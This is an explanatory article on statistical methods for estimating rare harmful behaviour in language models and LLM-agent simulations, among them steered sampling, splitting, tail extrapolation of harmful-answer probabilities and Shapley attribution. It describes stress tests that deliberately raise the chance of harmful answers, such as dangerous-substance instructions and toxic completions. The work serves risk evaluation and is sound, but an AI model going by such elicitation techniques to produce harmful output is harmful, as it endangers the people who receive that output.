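Language models are harder to alter in this way because a text is a long series of choices, and the event may depend on many of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. The altered model can write just the beginning of an answer and the original model the rest, which keeps the samples' weights from varying too much. Yang and colleagues report that this approach needed 10 to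 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling for harmful outputs with probabilities around one in 10,000. It requires some examples of the harmful behaviour, which are hard to find when the behaviour is very rare.

Yang and colleagues avoid this requirement by retraining a copy of the model. The training rewards a signal related to the event, such as the probability of a certain word, and penalises the copy for departing from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2. In most tests, the event was a particular token appearing in a short text.

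The savings were largest for the rarest events. For ten events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in texts of 50 tokens, about 1,100 texts from the altered model were enough to estimate the probability to within a factor of ten in 95% of attempts. Plain sampling would have needed about 92 million texts. Including the time to train the altered model, the estimated computing time fell by a factor of about 950, from 24.5 days to 37 minutes.

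The method helped much less with events that required three words in any order. For the rarest of these, with a probability of about one in 270,000, it was 11 times faster than plain sampling. For the four more common ones, training the copy took more computation than it saved. These results may be a better guide to interactions between agents, which also require several things to happen together. But there were only five such events, and none was as rare as the rarest single-token events, which partly explains why the method helped less.

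### When the altered model misses part of the event

An event can usually happen in several ways, and the altered simulation has to make all of them common. Let r be the share of altered runs that contain the event. Yang and colleagues show that with N runs, the square of the relative standard error is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first term is large if the event is still rare. In the second term, D measures how unevenly the alteration has raised the probabilities of the different ways the event can happen. D is zero if the alteration has raised them all by the same factor.

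Suppose harm can occur through email or through a shared file, each with probability one in two million, for a total of one in a million. The modeller thinks only of email, and alters the simulation in a way that raises the probability of harm by email to 10% but lowers that of harm by file to one in a billion. A set of 1,000 runs will almost always contain about 100 cases of harm by email and none by file, so the estimate will be half the true value, with nothing in the results to reveal the error.

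About once in a million such sets, one run will include the file route. Its weight is 500, so the estimate will jump to about 50%. The method is correct on average only because a very rare, enormous overestimate balances the usual underestimate. D is about 25 million, and reaching a standard error of 10% would take 25 billion runs, 250 times as many as plain sampling.

Yang and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem. They trained a copy to produce the word "connect", then used it to estimate the probability of broader events in which other words also counted. The error grew as they added alternative words. It also grew when the event required other words in addition to "connect", although in that case the copy covered every way the event could happen.

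The usual warning sign is very uneven weights. Yang and colleagues point out that this check covers only the runs the modeller has seen, so the weights may look even when the altered model misses a whole route. Comparing several simulations, each altered differently, would help catch missed routes, but only those that at least one of the simulations made common.

### Copying the runs that come close

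Splitting leaves the agents' behaviour unchanged and spends more computation on promising runs. It needs a score for how close a run has come to the event. The adaptive version works as follows:

1. Start 1,000 runs and score them.
2. Keep the 100 with the highest scores and record the lowest of these as the first level.
3. Copy the kept runs until there are 1,000 again, and let each copy continue with new random choices, without falling below the level.
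4. Repeat until enough runs reach the event.

The estimated probability of the event is the product of the shares of copies that passed each level. If a tenth of the copies pass each level and the event lies at the sixth, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 5,400 copies at each level, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate, provided the copies soon become independent of one another. This takes about 32,000 partial runs, compared with 100 million full runs for the same standard error if each run is simulated from the start.

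Splitting would suit a chain of events in which one agent finds a password and passes it to a second agent, which uses it to make a payment, because each step brings the run measurably closer to harm. It would not help with rare agents that meet purely at random, because a run just before such a meeting looks like any other and can't be scored as closer to it.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to very small language models of one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a random input made a particular token the model's top-rated one. Their score was the gap between that token's rating and the highest rating of any other token. Since text cannot change by small amounts, they applied the random changes to the numbers inside the model. They compared the results with probabilities from about 4.3 billion random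 inputs.

For the rarest events, importance sampling over input texts often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Another method, which recombined parts of the model's internal states, tended to estimate too high. Splitting had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some of its worst underestimates arose because a simple formula for the internal states did not fit the extremes well. The best method depended on the penalty for each type of mistake. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the recombination method did best, so a developer checking for catastrophic behaviour might well prefer it.

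Copying can also reduce variety too much. Yang and colleagues tried a related method that copies promising unfinished texts. Averaged over ten events, it was slightly less efficient than plain sampling, because most of the surviving texts came from a few openings. In a simulated population of agents, thousands of runs could similarly descend from the same early chance event.

### Extrapolating from near misses

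A developer can also estimate rare risks from ordinary tests by measuring how close each one came to failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model may answer the same query differently each time. A query that the model refuses in one test may still have a small probability, p, of producing a harmful answer. They measure p for each test query and convert it to the score

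ψ = −log(−log p).

Under fairly general conditions, the highest values of a random quantity tend towards one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel pattern, in which the highest scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of queries the model will receive after release.

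The exponent of p therefore shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a p of about 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The forecast is then 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low. The larger sets of queries came from the same source as the initial sets and were at most 1,000 times as large.

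The method fails when a released model receives a rare kind of input that was not in the tests. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) forecast how likely language models were to begin a response with an offensive word when real users wrote toxic prompts. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They argue that a better forecasting formula cannot fix this when a model's behaviour on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to its behaviour on unusual ones.

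They therefore retrained the models to make the forecast accurate. Their two main experiments were a game in which a language model had to keep a password secret and a small grid world with rare traps. Retraining reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of 60 in the first and 14 in the second. It also lowered the worst risks, so the models did not become predictable by becoming more dangerous. Retraining still requires examples of the rare inputs, but the later test does not.

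The same problem is severe for the rare pair. A test of 1,000 random meetings would almost certainly include none between two rare agents, and the risk in all the others might be close to zero. A line fitted to those scores would contain no information about what happens when two rare agents meet.

Schwarzer and Niekum nevertheless see one advantage in extrapolation, because importance sampling and splitting deliberately cause many failures, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. Agents with access to real tools or networks would need strict isolation during such tests.

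### Tracing an extreme event to particular actions

Once a simulation has produced an extreme event, the modeller can look for the agents and actions responsible. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. They start from a run in which every action is safe, restore the original actions one at a time, and record how much each adds to the risk. An action's Shapley value is the average amount it adds over all possible orders of restoring the actions.

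If two rare agents cause harm only together, whichever agent's action comes second in the order adds all of the risk. Each agent's action comes second half the time, so each agent gets half the blame, and actions with no effect get none. A method that removed one action at a time would blame each agent for the whole event, since removing either agent's action prevents it.

Four agents acting for five steps produce 20 actions and about a million combinations of real and safe actions. Tang and colleagues compared exact values for simulations of this size with estimates from a random sample, and found that a sample size of 1,000 usually gave nearly the same pattern. The number of replays grows in proportion to the number of actions, so the 100,000-agent opinion study, with its 800,000 actions, would need about 800 million replays. Because the replays reuse recorded actions, they need no new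 calls to a language model, but the other agents do not react when one agent's action changes.

Tang and colleagues applied the method to an economy, a stock market and a social network, all populated by LLM agents. In each, a small subset of agents and a few kinds of behaviour accounted for most of the risk. In the economy, for four of the five language models they tested, most of the risk leading to the extreme event had built up within about the first third of the run, whereas in the social network almost all of it built up just before the event.

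This difference could help modellers choose between the other methods. If risk builds up early, they might be able to base a score for splitting on the actions responsible. If it appears suddenly, there may be no useful score, and staging the dangerous meeting would probably work better. Tang and colleagues did not try either combination. Their method also doesn't estimate how often an event occurs, and it can start only after the event has appeared in at least one run.

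### Which methods researchers have tried on interacting agents

Most of the large savings come from tests of one language model at a time.

| Method | Tested on | What the modeller must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid model | Simulated epidemics among interacting people | Which individuals or contacts matter, and when averages are safe |
| Importance sampling | Single language models | How to recognise the event, and a change that makes every route to it more common |
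| Splitting | Single language models | A score that rises as the event gets closer |
| Tail extrapolation | Single language models; one agent in a grid world | A risk score, and tests that include every important kind of input |
| Shapley values | Small populations of interacting LLM agents | A threshold for the event, and a safe replacement for each action |

Applying the sampling methods to a population raises difficulties that these tests did not cover. In importance sampling, a run's weight is the product of one factor for each altered choice. If 1,000 agents each make one choice that the altered model makes only 1% more likely, the weight is 1/1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1/21,000. Modellers would therefore have to alter as few agents as possible, which again requires some idea of which ones matter. Using splitting on a population means copying every agent's memory, files and messages at each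 level, along with the state of any software they share.

All five methods need some prior idea of the event because each saves work by ignoring most of what could happen. A modeller who suspects only that something might go wrong cannot choose a score to raise or individuals to single out, but can still run ordinary simulations, or watch real use, with a broad check for harm. If n independent runs produce no detected failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure per run is about 3/n, and this covers only failures that the check can recognise.
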